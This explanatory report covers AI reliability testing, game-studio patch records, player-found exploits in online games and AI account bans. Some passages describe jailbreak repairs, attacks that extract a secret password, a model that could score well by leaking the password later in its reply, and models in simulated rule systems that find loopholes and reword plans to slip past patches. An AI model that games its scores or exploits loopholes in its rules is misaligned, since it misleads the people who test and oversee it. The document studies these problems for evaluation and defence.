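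Using estimates that take less compute, Angell and colleagues also found that the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude when another model rephrased the request without trying to trick the model being tested. In one case it rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A tester who tries only one wording may therefore learn little about what will happen when thousands of people ask the same question in their own words.

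With these better estimates, extreme value theory reliably predicted the worst-case risk on unseen requests. But the test was fairly easy, because the "deployment" set was only slightly more than twice the size of the evaluation set, and the random split put rewordings of the same original requests in both.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested Jones and colleagues' method under harder conditions. They used prompts that people had sent to a chatbot and that the dataset marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The method's forecasts of this probability were too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

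This result is worse than the one Jones and colleagues reported, and the choice of prompts may explain part of the difference. Jones and colleagues generated the queries for each substance from the same instructions, so they probably resembled one another more than real users' messages do.

Schwarzer and Niekum also worked out where the errors come from. Random variation in the top few scores usually pushes the forecast slightly too high. If the true relationship is curved rather than straight, the forecast can be too high or too low. The most worrying error occurs when the test set lacks a rare but dangerous kind of input, because the line then describes only the ordinary inputs and the forecast can be far too low.

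In an experiment designed around this problem, a model had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. By the formula for n trials, a test set of 44 prompts has only a 13% chance of containing such an attack, while a deployment set of 891 has a 94% chance. Testers who use the forecasting method therefore don't need to see a failure, but they do need to sample every kind of input that could cause one. If one kind makes up one in 10 million messages, they need to sample 30 million messages to have a 95% chance of including it.

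OpenAI's Deployment Simulation tests new models on realistic inputs from recorded conversations, but it too loses resolution when events are rare enough, according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). Red teamers can search for dangerous inputs directly. A successful search shows that a failure is possible, but as Jones and colleagues point out, the failure may be too rare ever to happen in practice, and red teamers can miss others by looking in the wrong place.

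Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model instead of the forecast. If a model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, nobody can forecast well from the common ones alone. They therefore trained models to bring their riskiest scores closer to the line. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of about three.

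A model could learn to score well without becoming safer, for example by giving away the password later in its reply, where the score doesn't count it. In a check of 8,064 longer replies per model, the original 4-billion-parameter model leaked the password 388 times and the trained one never did. The largest of the trained models had 8 billion parameters. Training it took many examples of the rare attacks, and a developer won't have examples of a kind of attack that nobody has thought of yet.

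## What patch records and repair experiments show

Bishop and Bloomfield's reliability theory assumes that every repair works. Game studios often publish notes with their updates, so researchers can check that assumption against thousands of real repairs. Some faults came back after a studio had announced a fix, and developers often blamed narrow repairs and too little testing. Repairs to an AI system are harder to check, because the system may answer a prompt wrongly one day and correctly the next even though nobody has changed anything.

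### Which faults studios fix

In *We’ll Fix It in Post*, Truelove, de Almeida and Ahmed (2021) studied a year of update notes for each of 30 popular games on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games. They chose the games with the most players on 23 June 2020. A script picked out lines with words such as "fix" or "corrected", and two of the researchers sorted these lines by type of fault. They found 12,122 bug fixes in 723 updates.

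An earlier study listed 11 types of game fault, mainly from videos of games going wrong and players' complaints. Truelove and colleagues added nine, including crashes and exploits. The table groups all 20 by the part of the game they affect.

| Part of the game | Fault types |
|---|---|
| Display and sound | information, graphics, user interface, audio, camera |
| Players and characters | actions that players wrongly can or can't perform, behaviour of computer-controlled characters, exploits |
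| Objects | position, collisions, objects outside the intended space, objects that wrongly appear or disappear, wrong object states, clashes between object properties |
| Events | wrong trigger, wrong rate or order, wrong interruption |
| Running of the program | wrong values, hardware and performance problems, crashes |

Information faults, such as an item description that gives the wrong damage figure, were the most common. Graphics and action faults came next, and camera faults, interrupted events and exploits were the rarest. Truelove and colleagues suggest that automated tests might catch more of the information and graphics faults, since neither type involves much interaction. That may be optimistic for graphics, because AI agents still miss many visual faults that people notice.

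The researchers also surveyed developers and received 47 usable responses from 610 invitations. Some respondents said that studios leave information until the end of development and then run out of time. They attributed action faults to the number of possible combinations. A game with only 20 actions has 3.2 million five-action sequences, and the result of each may depend on where the player is and what happened earlier.

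The ranking may partly reflect the habits of a few studios. Warframe, War Thunder, Path of Exile and ARK: Survival Evolved supplied 357 of the 723 updates, while Skyrim supplied one.

### Which faults come back

Warframe's August 2019 patch notes listed a fix for a test that players couldn't complete if they fell off the starting platform. The September notes contained an identical line, so the first fix had probably failed.

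To find more cases like this, Truelove and colleagues searched each game's notes for pairs of lines with very similar wording, then read the matches. They discarded vague matches, such as five ARK updates that announced a fix for "a server crash", because these could have been five different crashes. They kept a pair from Dead by Daylight in which both lines described a crash when players changed the graphics quality on the same set of maps. This method probably undercounts failed repairs, because it misses any second fix that the studio described in different words or released outside the one-year window.

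Crashes came back most often, followed by graphics faults and wrongly triggered events. A developer in the survey explained that a crash report usually identifies one piece of code that passed on bad data. Correcting that piece is much easier than making sure no other piece can do the same, so the crash returns when different code passes on bad data. Other respondents said that later changes bring old crashes back, or that a colleague accidentally removes the fix when combining two versions of the code.

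When asked what makes faults recur in general, 16 respondents mentioned testing, four game design and four code quality. One complained that tests check the latest fix but not how it interacts with everything else. Seven of the 22 people who described the main challenges of fixing bugs said faults were hard to reproduce or trace to their origin.

Failed repairs weaken Bishop and Bloomfield's bound. If each repair works with probability s, the bound rises from N/(e·t) to N/(e·s·t), so it doubles if half of all repairs fail. The adjusted bound leaves out any new faults that the repairs introduce.

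### Urgent updates

Some faults can't wait for the next regular patch. Lin, Bezemer and Hassan (2017), in *Studying the Urgent Updates of Popular Games on the Steam Platform*, counted an update as urgent if it met at least one of these conditions:

- the studio called it a hotfix
- the studio released it on the same day as the previous update
- it came unusually soon by that game's own standards

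Among 2,419 update notes for the 50 most popular games in January 2016, the researchers found 148 hotfixes, 162 same-day updates and 47 unusually early ones. Warframe, for example, typically went eight days between updates, and an update counted as unusually early if it came after fewer than five. Forty of the games had at least one of these urgent updates, and the other ten had published fewer than seven updates each. An extended version of the study appears in Dayi Lin's doctoral thesis, *How Can Game Developers Leverage Data from Online Distribution Platforms* (Lin, 2019).

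Features that didn't work were the most common reason, appearing in 64% of the urgent notes. Crashes appeared in 39% and visual faults in 32%, and many notes gave several reasons. More than a third of the notes described changes to the game's rules, either to close a loophole or to adjust a number such as how soon items appear.

Truelove and colleagues used the same conditions and added unusually short notes as a sign of urgency. They measured severity as the share of each fault type's fixes that appeared in urgent updates. Crashes ranked highest, with 219 of 580 fixes (38%) in urgent updates. The measure is rough because a studio may add minor fixes to an update that is already urgent, but the surveyed developers also considered crashes severe.

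The two sources differ on exploits. Exploits ranked behind only crashes and action faults in the share of developers who strongly agreed that they were likely to severely harm a game, yet they had the lowest share of fixes in urgent updates. Truelove and colleagues do not determine why. Studios may fix some exploits on their own servers, which would not require a player download or produce a note for researchers to study. Lin suggests this as one reason why only 3% of urgent notes mentioned security.

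Developers of about a third of the games in Lin's study released each change soon after finishing it, while the rest saved changes for larger updates. Of the frequently updated games, 93% had at least one same-day update, compared with 40% of the others. Lin and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in hotfixes or unusually early updates, although *Hot Fixing Software* (2024), a review of research on urgent repairs, describes the result as a link between frequent updates and urgent updates in general.

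Patch records don't establish that frequent updates cause emergencies. A studio that updates every two or three days will sometimes release two updates on one day without any emergency. Studios that save up their changes may test them better, but they may also leave a fault in place until the next big update.

### What update notes leave out

A fix appears in patch notes only if a fault existed, somebody found it, and the studio chose to repair it and announced the repair. Information faults may be at the top of the list because games have so many of them, but they may also be easy for players to spot and for studios to correct.

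Before release, a studio may know about many faults that it won't repair. *Tracking Down Game Bugs* (Mullich, 2015), a video game producer's account, describes databases that often hold thousands of bugs. The team marks some as "can't reproduce" and others as "will not fix" if they are minor enough to ship with the game. These faults may remain in the game for years without appearing in any update note. Update notes also omit faults that nobody has found, so they can't be used to calculate what share of a game's faults its testers missed.

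Studios also leave some repairs out of their patch notes. They labeled only 10% of the same-day updates in Lin's study as hotfixes, and for most they didn't explain why a second update was necessary that day. Lin concludes that developers rarely admit their mistakes. The studio behind the survival game Rust published its notes on Twitter, so a search of Steam would miss them. Truelove and colleagues found that small updates were especially likely to be missing from Steam, so they mostly used the games' own websites. Lin relied on Steam and treats the resulting counts as minimums.

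Some urgent updates weren't repairs. About 4% announced new content for sale or download, and one Rust update added a censorship feature that Steam had requested.

### How to check a repair

After fixing a crash, a programmer can repeat the steps that caused it and then run regression tests to check that existing features still work. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) applies a strict version of this procedure to security repairs written by AI. It rebuilds the program, runs each attack ten times, and then runs the project's tests and the test that human developers wrote for their own fix.

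The attack runs ten times because some software faults are intermittent. A fault that appears in half of all runs has only a 0.1% chance of not appearing in any of the ten, but one that appears in a tenth of runs has a 35% chance.

A repair can be bad even when the fault stops appearing. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) examined 31 AI-written patches that prevented crashes in the kernel, the core of an operating system. After comparing them with the developers' fixes, the researchers judged 10 plausibly correct, 7 helpful but not aimed at the root cause, and 14 wrong. This is much like the game developer's complaint about crash reports, since the patch stops the symptom without fixing the cause.

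Both problems are worse in AI models, because their replies vary between runs and fixing one behaviour can affect others.

In *PatchBench*, Canesse and Le Bail (2026) measured such side effects in repairs against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. For each harmful prompt, they wrote close variants with the same intent, harmless prompts with the same structure, and harmless prompts with the same key words. A good repair should block the harmful variants without affecting the harmless prompts. Some repairs hardly affected the model's general abilities but severely degraded its performance on the harmless prompts. A developer who tested only the original jailbreak and a general benchmark would have approved these repairs.

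### Fifteen repairs to an AI game coach

*TactiNavi* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the video game company Tencent's tests of an AI coach inside a live commercial open-world game. Players ask the coach which characters to use in battle or how to spend a scarce resource. The right answer depends on what the player owns and on the current version of the game.

Tencent repaired the coach by editing the strategy knowledge that the language model receives and the rules for writing replies, without retraining the model. This should make side effects easier to control. Two rounds of edits went live over three consecutive two-day periods, and the researchers later grouped the edits into 15 units by topic. They sampled 1,122 coaching turns, each a single reply to a player's request, and set aside the 360 turns from the last period only for testing.

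For each test, the researchers froze the player's request, the conversation so far, the state of the player's game and the results of earlier steps. Each version of the coach then wrote only the final reply, twice. The same language model graded the replies without knowing which version had written them, and automatic checks confirmed details such as whether the player owned the recommended characters. The final version scored only 0.6 percentage points higher than the first, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.2 to 3.4.

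The researchers also reran the first version without changing anything, and it correctly answered 38.4% of the turns it had failed before. Its overall score rose by only 0.6 points, so it must also have got many previously correct turns wrong. The table applies these two figures to an invented set of 1,000 turns, 170 of which failed at first, a rate close to that in the coach's logs.

| First run | Right on the rerun | Wrong on the rerun | Total |
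|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 771 | 59 | 830 |
| Wrong | 65 | 105 | 170 |
| Total | 836 | 164 | 1,000 |

A developer who edits the rules and then retries only the 170 failures will see 65 apparent repairs, even if the edit does nothing, and will miss the 59 new failures among the turns they didn't retry. This is regression to the mean. Cases chosen for a bad result tend to do better the next time because part of the bad result was luck.

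The rerun corrected some of the failures, but fewer than the 83% expected if every turn had the same 17% chance of failing. If every failure had a fixed cause, it would have corrected none. This suggests a mixture of lasting faults and chance, although inconsistent grading probably contributes too.

The Tencent researchers then wrote six corrections for three kinds of mistake, such as recommending characters the player couldn't use. Half of the corrections dealt with particular characters or cases and half with the general mechanism. The specific corrections recovered 39.1% of the failures and the general ones 40.7%, only slightly more than the 38.4% recovered without any correction. Correctness changed by an average of −0.6 points with the specific corrections and +0.7 points with the general ones.

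### Comparing the repair with no repair

A fair test therefore runs the old and new versions on the same turns, including turns that the old version got right. If Q is the score for a turn, averaged over repeated replies, the effect of the repair is

effect = average of (Q with the repair − Q without it)

Running the old version against itself shows how large a difference can arise by chance. Liu, Yuan and colleagues built a release test on this principle. It has four main conditions:

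- On the turns that the repair is meant to improve, the 95% confidence interval for the gain must lie above zero.
- The repair must fix new failures at least half as often as it fixed the failures used to develop it.
- Scores on turns that the repair can't affect must change no more than they do in an unchanged rerun.
- On other affected turns, correctness must not fall by more than three points, and neither may the share of questions that the coach answers.

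The researchers set these conditions before looking at the results but applied them only after the edits had gone live. One of the 15 units passed, and 13 showed no gain beyond chance variation. The remaining unit gained 25.0 points on the turns it was meant to improve and lost 20.8 points on other turns it affected. A repair like this would help overall only if the intended turns made up more than 45% of all the turns it affects.

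Liu, Yuan and colleagues conclude that the 13 units did nothing, but their evidence isn't strong enough for that. A small test can easily miss a real improvement. If a share d of turns changes between right and wrong from one run to the next, a comparison of n turns with one reply per version has a margin of error of roughly

1.96 × √(d/n)

In the invented example, d is 0.124 because 124 of the 1,000 turns changed. This gives a margin of about 7 points for 100 turns and 2 points for 1,000. One of the real comparisons, covering 72 turns affected by the second round of edits, showed a gain of 2.8 points with a confidence interval from −4.2 to 10.3, so the second round may have done nothing or helped quite a lot.

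The grading was also unreliable. Before the automatic checks, human experts agreed with only 56% of the model's decisions to mark a reply as wrong, and the model found only 53% of the errors that the experts found. Random grading mistakes tend to make a real improvement look smaller. None of the six test corrections was known to work, so the experiment shows that the release test rejects weak repairs but gives little evidence about how often it accepts good ones.

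The finding about reruns is much more secure because it doesn't depend on the quality of the edits. It should apply to any AI system whose replies vary, although the 38.4% figure is specific to this coach and grading method.

Two repairs can also interfere with each other. On 26 turns affected by both new knowledge and new reply rules, the knowledge alone raised correctness by 7.7 points, but the combined effect was 9.6 points lower than the sum of the separate effects. The sample is tiny, but the result resembles the game developers' complaints about features that work separately and fail together. This is a good reason to test changes together, as users will receive them.

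Tests on recorded turns can also miss weaknesses that appear in slightly different circumstances. When the researchers gave the coach its strategy advice as ordinary prose, 82.5% of its replies to recorded requests were correct. With advice that stated explicit conditions, such as requiring the player to own a support character, the figure was 82.0%. The researchers then altered the player's situation so that a condition was false or unknown. The coach misapplied the prose advice 18.1% of the time and the conditional advice 10.4% of the time, a difference that narrowly missed significance in one of the paper's two statistical tests. Testers can use the same method to check repairs, by changing the one fact that should change the answer and seeing whether it does.

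Before repairing a reply, the developer has to find the one that caused the problem. Experts examined 48 player complaints and found 12 unfounded, and some of the valid ones concerned a reply from several turns earlier. Tencent's coach therefore keeps a record of the knowledge, rules and player data behind each reply. With these records, the system rejected nine of the 12 unfounded complaints but recognised only about half of the valid ones.

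Failed repairs are worth recording as well. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that repairs the software around an AI agent and tests each repair on tasks that weren't used in development. When it rejects a repair, it records the reason so that it doesn't propose the same change again. Game studios keep their bug databases after release for a similar purpose.

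### Patches that leave the loophole open

Some repairs fail because the system keeps searching for ways around them. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), Liu, Mou and colleagues studied this in 72 simulated rule systems, covering subjects such as airline tickets and drug patents. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that earn a high reward.

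In each round, the model being trained reads the rules and writes plans for scoring as many points as possible. It is not told to look for loopholes. A second model works out what would happen and awards the points. Only permitted plans earn a reward, and those that beat the previous best score earn more. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the system writes a patch in plain language and adds it to the rules for the next round.

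Thirty-two of the simulations used real regulations with later amendments removed. On average, the model found loopholes matching 61% of those amendments. The researchers then extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of these simulations.

| Simulated rules | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Round with the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 |
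| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 |

The patches made exploitation harder. Scores peaked by round 50 in all five simulations, and in four of them no plan passed in the last round. The total number of loopholes found kept rising throughout the 100 rounds, but a running total can never fall, so the rise doesn't mean the patches failed.

More worryingly, later plans in the drug patent and credit card simulations kept the same basic trick and adapted their language to the patches. Liu, Mou and colleagues found that many patches banned a visible way of earning points without changing what made the trick work. Similarly, some airline travellers buy a connecting flight when it costs less than a direct flight to the connecting city, then leave at the connection. Banning this on one route would leave the price difference in place on all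 the others.

When penalties were multiplied by 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but eventually found nearly as many of the historical ones. In a separate test on three of the simulations, the best of several training changes reduced the share of historical loopholes found only from 70% to 57%.

The simulation differs from real repairs in several ways. The long runs cover five sets of rules and one fairly small open model, although four other open models also found loopholes in shorter runs. AI models wrote the patches and judged the plans. Human reviewers agreed with 93 of 100 judgements about whether a plan matched a historical amendment, but their agreement doesn't show that the plans would work in real life. Liu, Mou and colleagues present the results as evidence that the mechanism exists, not as a measure of real-world damage.

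A patch in this experiment is also much weaker than a patch to a game. If a studio changes the code so that players can't walk through a wall, clever wording won't get them through it. The experiment's patches are sentences that one model has to follow and another has to interpret, so they are closer to the written instructions a company gives its chatbot.

The experiment also retrains the model after every round, rewarding it for finding whatever the patches missed. A released model doesn't adapt this way once its training has finished, although its users can. The results are therefore most relevant to companies that train the next version on feedback from live use, because a loophole that pleased users or raised a score could earn a reward before anyone recognised it as a fault.

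## Exploits discovered by players in online games

Update notes list what a studio repaired, but rarely who found the fault or what they did with it first. Developers sometimes publish a fuller account after a fault has damaged a game's economy or disrupted play for everyone. In four such cases, from 2005 to 2026, players' motives affected how long the fault stayed hidden and how much the studio could put right.

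### Free materials in EVE Online

EVE Online is a space game in which all players share one universe and economy. Its developer, CCP, let players build starbases with reactors that turned rare materials from moons into more valuable ones. Once an hour, the control program checked that each reactor had its ingredients and then moved the products into storage. To save computing time, it skipped any reactor with nothing connected to its input, because such a reactor should never have been able to start.

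But a player could disconnect a running reactor. The program then stopped updating the reactor's record, which still showed output from the previous hour. Storage therefore received another hour's output every hour, made from nothing, according to CCP's *War makes thieves and peace hangs them*.

When CCP discovered the exploit in December 2008, seven player-run corporations were using it in 232 reactors at 178 starbases. Three of them had made 88% of the profit. CCP estimated the total profit at 6 to 12 trillion ISK, the game's currency. That was small compared with the 964 trillion ISK players traded on the market in 2008, but the exploit accounted for roughly 35% of the market for one material, ferrogel, according to Engadget (2008).

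The fault was probably about four years old. In *Update regarding the Starbase exploit* (2008), CCP confirmed that players could have used it since February 2007, and assumed that it had existed since starbases were introduced in November 2004. Players exploited it on a small scale until 2007, when rising prices made larger operations worthwhile.

CCP finally learned of the exploit from a player's report, which sat in a queue for five days before anyone at the company read it. CCP later found three earlier reports, two from October 2005 and one from October 2007. Staff had treated each as one player's problem. They closed one of the resulting bug reports because they couldn't reproduce the fault, and CCP had no procedure at the time to ensure that reports included the steps needed to do so.

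Market data hadn't revealed the exploit either. Ferrogel prices fell and sales rose in mid-2008, but sales had been growing for years. CCP's economist also told players that the exploiters had used most of the materials themselves or traded them outside the open market, according to Engadget.

CCP made a simple fix so that the program processes disconnected reactors like any others. Staff searched the database for every reactor in the faulty state, then flew to the starbases and destroyed them. CCP eventually banned 134 accounts and removed large amounts of currency, valuable blueprints and some of the biggest ships in the game.

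CCP could not undo some of the effects. Two of the corporations, including the one with the largest operation, had sold their gains to other players for real money. Honest producers had also spent months selling ferrogel at lower prices. CCP restored old databases to investigate who had used the exploit and when, but rolling the live game back to before the exploit would have erased years of everyone's play.

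### Duplicated gold in Diablo III

Players of Blizzard's role-playing game Diablo III could buy and sell items and gold for real money in an auction house. In May 2013, an update raised the size of gold stacks for sale from 1 million to 10 million. The larger stacks exposed a coding error, and players who cancelled a very large sale got back more gold than they had put in, according to a statement by Blizzard's production director, John Hight, reprinted in Engadget's *Proceeds from Diablo III auction house exploit to be donated to charity* (2013).

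Game Developer's *Diablo III economy broken by an integer overflow bug*, a community post, works through an example. A 32-bit number has only 2^32, or 4,294,967,296, possible values, and a count that goes past the last one starts again from zero, like a car's odometer. A player who offered 600 of the new stacks was offering 6 billion gold, but the program recorded

6,000,000,000 − 4,294,967,296 = 1,705,032,704

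It deducted 1.7 billion gold and returned 6 billion when the player cancelled. Six hundred of the old stacks would have totalled only 600 million, far too little to cause the error.

Volunteers had tried the update on a public test server for a few weeks. According to the post, Blizzard added the stack change at the last minute and never tested it there. Players found the fault soon after release, and popular streamers showed their viewers how to exploit it. But the exploit required billions of gold to start, and Blizzard found that only 415 players had used it for personal gain.

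After players reported the bug, Blizzard closed the auction houses in the Americas and suspended gold trading. It wrote, tested and released a fix the same day. Other regions hadn't received the update yet, so they got a corrected version on schedule. The regional release worked like a staged rollout, though the first stage covered two continents.

Blizzard then banned the exploiters or restored their individual accounts to an earlier state. It considered restoring the whole game, as some players wanted, but refused because the servers would have been down for a long time and everyone would have lost their progress since the update.

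By the time of Hight's statement, Blizzard had recovered more than 85% of the excess gold and was still looking for the rest. Players who hadn't taken part kept the gold and items they had received in trades that day, which probably included some of the exploiters' gold. Blizzard donated the exploiters' real-money proceeds, and its own fees on their sales, to a children's charity.

### An escaped disease in World of Warcraft

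On 13 September 2005, Blizzard added a dungeon to World of Warcraft whose final monster infected players with a disease called Corrupted Blood. It damaged its victims and spread to anyone nearby, but Blizzard meant it to stay in the dungeon. In PC Gamer's *How Blizzard coped with World of Warcraft's blood plague*, Blizzard's engineers explain that it escaped through players' animal companions, or pets. When a player dismissed an infected pet, the game saved the infection with it. When the player summoned the pet again in a city, the game did not check whether they were still in the dungeon.

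Lofgren and Fefferman (2007) estimated in *The untapped potential of virtual game worlds* that an infected character could infect about 100 others an hour in the crowded cities, although they had little data. Computer-controlled shopkeepers and guards also caught the disease and passed it on without dying.

Nobody knows which player first brought the disease out of the dungeon, and it was probably an accident. Geoff Goodman, who designed the dungeon's boss fights, said in GamesRadar's *There was just a panic* that he hadn't thought much of the early reports, because catching the disease this way took an unusual sequence of steps. But the game had an estimated 4 million players, and the disease reached the cities on the first day.

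The outbreak was obvious because skeletons filled the streets, but Blizzard took days to work out the cause. By then some players were deliberately infecting themselves and teleporting to other cities. Others tried to heal the sick, which Lofgren and Fefferman think may have prolonged the outbreak by keeping infected characters alive to spread the disease.

Blizzard tried to quarantine infected players and failed. It also reset the servers and released several hotfixes. The engineers had to choose between searching every pet on every server and adding a check each time a player summoned one. According to PC Gamer, nearly a month passed before they fully solved the problem by making pets immune.

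The dead characters could all revive, so players mainly lost time. Researchers did not get a detailed record of the outbreak. Fefferman asked Blizzard to preserve the data, but the company said it was worried about fixing the bug, not logging data for her, according to Utne Reader's *A User-Friendly Computer Virus*.

Corrupted Blood escaped again in 2024. Wowhead's *Super Spreader Debuff from Brackenhide Hollow Now Hotfixed* (2026) describes how a disease from a different dungeon spread through the cities of one server in July 2026 and killed low-level characters. Blizzard released a hotfix within hours, although this disease also seemed less infectious. Twenty years of experience had apparently taught the studio to fix this kind of mistake faster, but not to prevent it.

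### Copied grenades in ARC Raiders

ARC Raiders is an online shooter in which players collect equipment and try to leave the map alive with it. In February 2026, an inventory bug let players make unlimited copies of items such as grenades. They filled fights with explosives and sold copied items to the game's merchants, according to Gfinity Esports' *Embark Confirms Crackdown on ARC Raiders Dupe Exploit*.

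The developer, Embark Studios, didn't say who found the fault or how long it had existed. Players first reported it on 10 February, according to Game8. The next day's patch notes, reprinted in MP1st's *ARC Raiders Update on February 11 Removes Infinite Ammo Glitch* (2026), listed a fix. HotHardware's *Arc Raiders Finally Starts Cracking Down On Duplication Exploit Cheaters* (2026) reports that one streamer's videos about the exploit had more than 130,000 views.

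Deciding whom to punish took longer than the repair because Embark Studios had to check reports against its data and separate accidents from repeated, intentional abuse. On 17 February, its *An Update on Recent Exploits and Corrective Actions* (2026) attributed the exploits to a design flaw and announced warnings for minor cases, removal of coins that players had gained, and suspensions for severe cases. Removing coins did not undo the matches in which other players had already lost fights and equipment to copied grenades.

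The February fix closed only some of the ways to copy items. After another emergency update in April, one player guessed that this was about the seventh duplication "fix", according to Vice's *Arc Raiders emergency update fixes duplication glitch and major exploits* (2026). Embark patched another method on 9 July, according to Insider Gaming's *ARC Raiders Dupe Glitch Explained*. The developers surveyed about recurring faults also complained about narrow repairs.

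### Why some players hide an exploit and others publish it

The EVE corporations needed to keep the exploit secret, because if more players had known about it, the extra supply would have pushed prices down further and somebody would probably have reported it sooner. CCP found that the corporations kept the method within their own groups and traded in other goods to hide what they were doing.

Streamers benefit from showing an exploit to as many people as possible, and so do glitch hunters who want credit for a discovery. Players who spread Corrupted Blood had no need for secrecy either, because the visible chaos was the reward. One told GamesRadar that the sight of an empty city brought "a smug sense of satisfaction".

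Other players have reasons to report an exploit. *Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games* (Backus, 2025) reports that interviewees often found glitches funny, at least the first few times, but objected when someone used one to gain an advantage over other people. Backus interviewed only six players, some of them acquaintances, so the study can't show how common this view is. The view is consistent with the EVE, Diablo III and ARC Raiders cases, in which players reported the exploits.

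Publication has two opposite effects, which a simple model can separate. Suppose k players use an exploit, each gains v per day, and each player's use alerts the operator at an average rate of h times per day. The operator then learns of the exploit after an average of 1/(h·k) days and needs another R days to stop it. On average,

total gain = k·v·(1/(h·k) + R) = v/h + k·v·R

The first term doesn't depend on the number of players, because a larger group gains more per day but also reveals the exploit sooner. The second term is what players gain while the operator works on the problem, and it grows with every player who copies the exploit.

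For example, suppose each player gains a million gold a day and has about a 1% chance per day of alerting the operator. If the operator needs two days after the alert to stop the exploit, ten players gain 120 million gold in total and 1,000 players gain 2.1 billion. If the operator can stop it in a tenth of a day, the total for 1,000 players falls to 200 million.

Secrecy lowers h, so the first term can become very large, as it did in EVE. A public video almost eliminates the first term, because the operator can watch it too, but it may sharply increase k. Publication is therefore least harmful when the operator can respond quickly, for example by closing an auction house. Among other things, the model leaves out that many players can't use every exploit they hear about. In Diablo III, most viewers didn't have the billions of gold the exploit required.

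Secrecy also distorts the record of past exploits. Suppose a group of games contains 100 conspicuous exploits, of which the operators find 99, and 100 well-hidden ones, of which they find 10. The record will contain 109 exploits, 91% of them conspicuous, although half of all the exploits were well hidden. We can't tell from case reports like these four how common exploits are or how many remain hidden. Even the EVE case might be missing from the record if CCP had handled the December 2008 report as it had handled the first three.

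### What an operator can do about an exploit

Most of the tools for dealing with an exploit also affect players who had nothing to do with it.

| Tool | What it achieves | Cost to innocent players |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling a feature | Stops the exploit before anyone understands the cause | Nobody can use the feature |
| Hotfix | Removes the known fault | Possible new faults, because there is little time for testing |
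| Account bans | Stop known exploiters from continuing | Players banned by mistake lose their access |
| Removing gains | Takes copied goods out of the economy | Honest buyers may lose what they paid for, and the search takes time |
| Restoring everyone's saved data | Undoes the exploit's effects inside the game | Everyone loses their progress since the save |

Developers can disable a feature quickly, but it can stay disabled for much longer than the repair takes. Blizzard fixed the Diablo III bug within a day but, according to Kotaku Australia, kept the auction houses closed for about five days while staff checked the transactions.

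The longer an exploit stays hidden, the more play people lose when the operator restores everyone's data. If a million people play for three hours a day, going back one day erases 3 million hours of play, and going back four years erases more than 4 billion. Restoring data is therefore most practical when the operator finds the exploit quickly, when copied goods have had little time to spread and the alternatives are easier too. Blizzard avoided most of the loss by restoring only the exploiters' accounts, but a studio can do this only if it can tell from its records who took part. CCP admitted that its starbase logs had been far too poor to help staff with the early reports.

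Bans depend on the same records, and unusual behaviour isn't always abuse. Embark Studios uses machine learning to look for cheating in players' telemetry. Its *Ensuring Fair Play* (2026) describes how hard it is to tell cheats from disabled players who use similar devices to control the game. A member of staff reviews every appeal against a ban. The document gives no error rate, so outsiders can't tell how often the system accuses the wrong person.

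### Bans and distillation in AI services

AI companies also look for misuse in account activity and ban the accounts responsible. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a combination of automatic detection and user reports, much like a game studio's telemetry and player complaints.

Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (*Platform Security*, 2025) and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025). The number rose to 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, January 2026) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, July 2026).

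The nearly eightfold jump could have causes other than increased misuse. Anthropic may have gained users or improved its detection, and one person can open many accounts. The grounds for a ban may also have widened. The 2025 editions mention only violations of the usage policy, while the 2026 editions add violations of the terms of service and of the rules on which countries can use Claude.

Users appealed about 36,000 of the bans from late 2024, and Anthropic reversed about 1,500. They appealed about 35,000 of those from early 2025, and about 1,000 were reversed. In both periods, Anthropic reversed roughly one in 700 of all bans. The true share of mistaken bans could be much higher, because an innocent user may switch to another chatbot instead of appealing. Only 3% to 4% of appeals succeeded, but people who know they broke the rules can appeal too.

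Banned people often come back under other names. Some of the EVE exploiters had moved their gains to other characters, and CCP had to trace connected accounts. The largest publicly reported AI cases involve many more accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, so many may have looked ordinary when viewed separately.

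In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made a broader accusation in a joint advisory, naming those three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The advisory described operators who automatically switched routes when a provider blocked one. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. They were more cautious about the Chinese state, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

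None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, and a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The accusations come from the Chinese companies' competitors and a rival government, although the advisory names the models each company allegedly targeted.

The dispute is about unauthorised extraction, as a Reuters story carried by MyJoyOnline puts it, rather than distillation itself. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that leading developers routinely use on their own models. Some people in the industry also see a double standard. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pointed out the irony that Anthropic had trained its models on huge amounts of internet data without asking permission.

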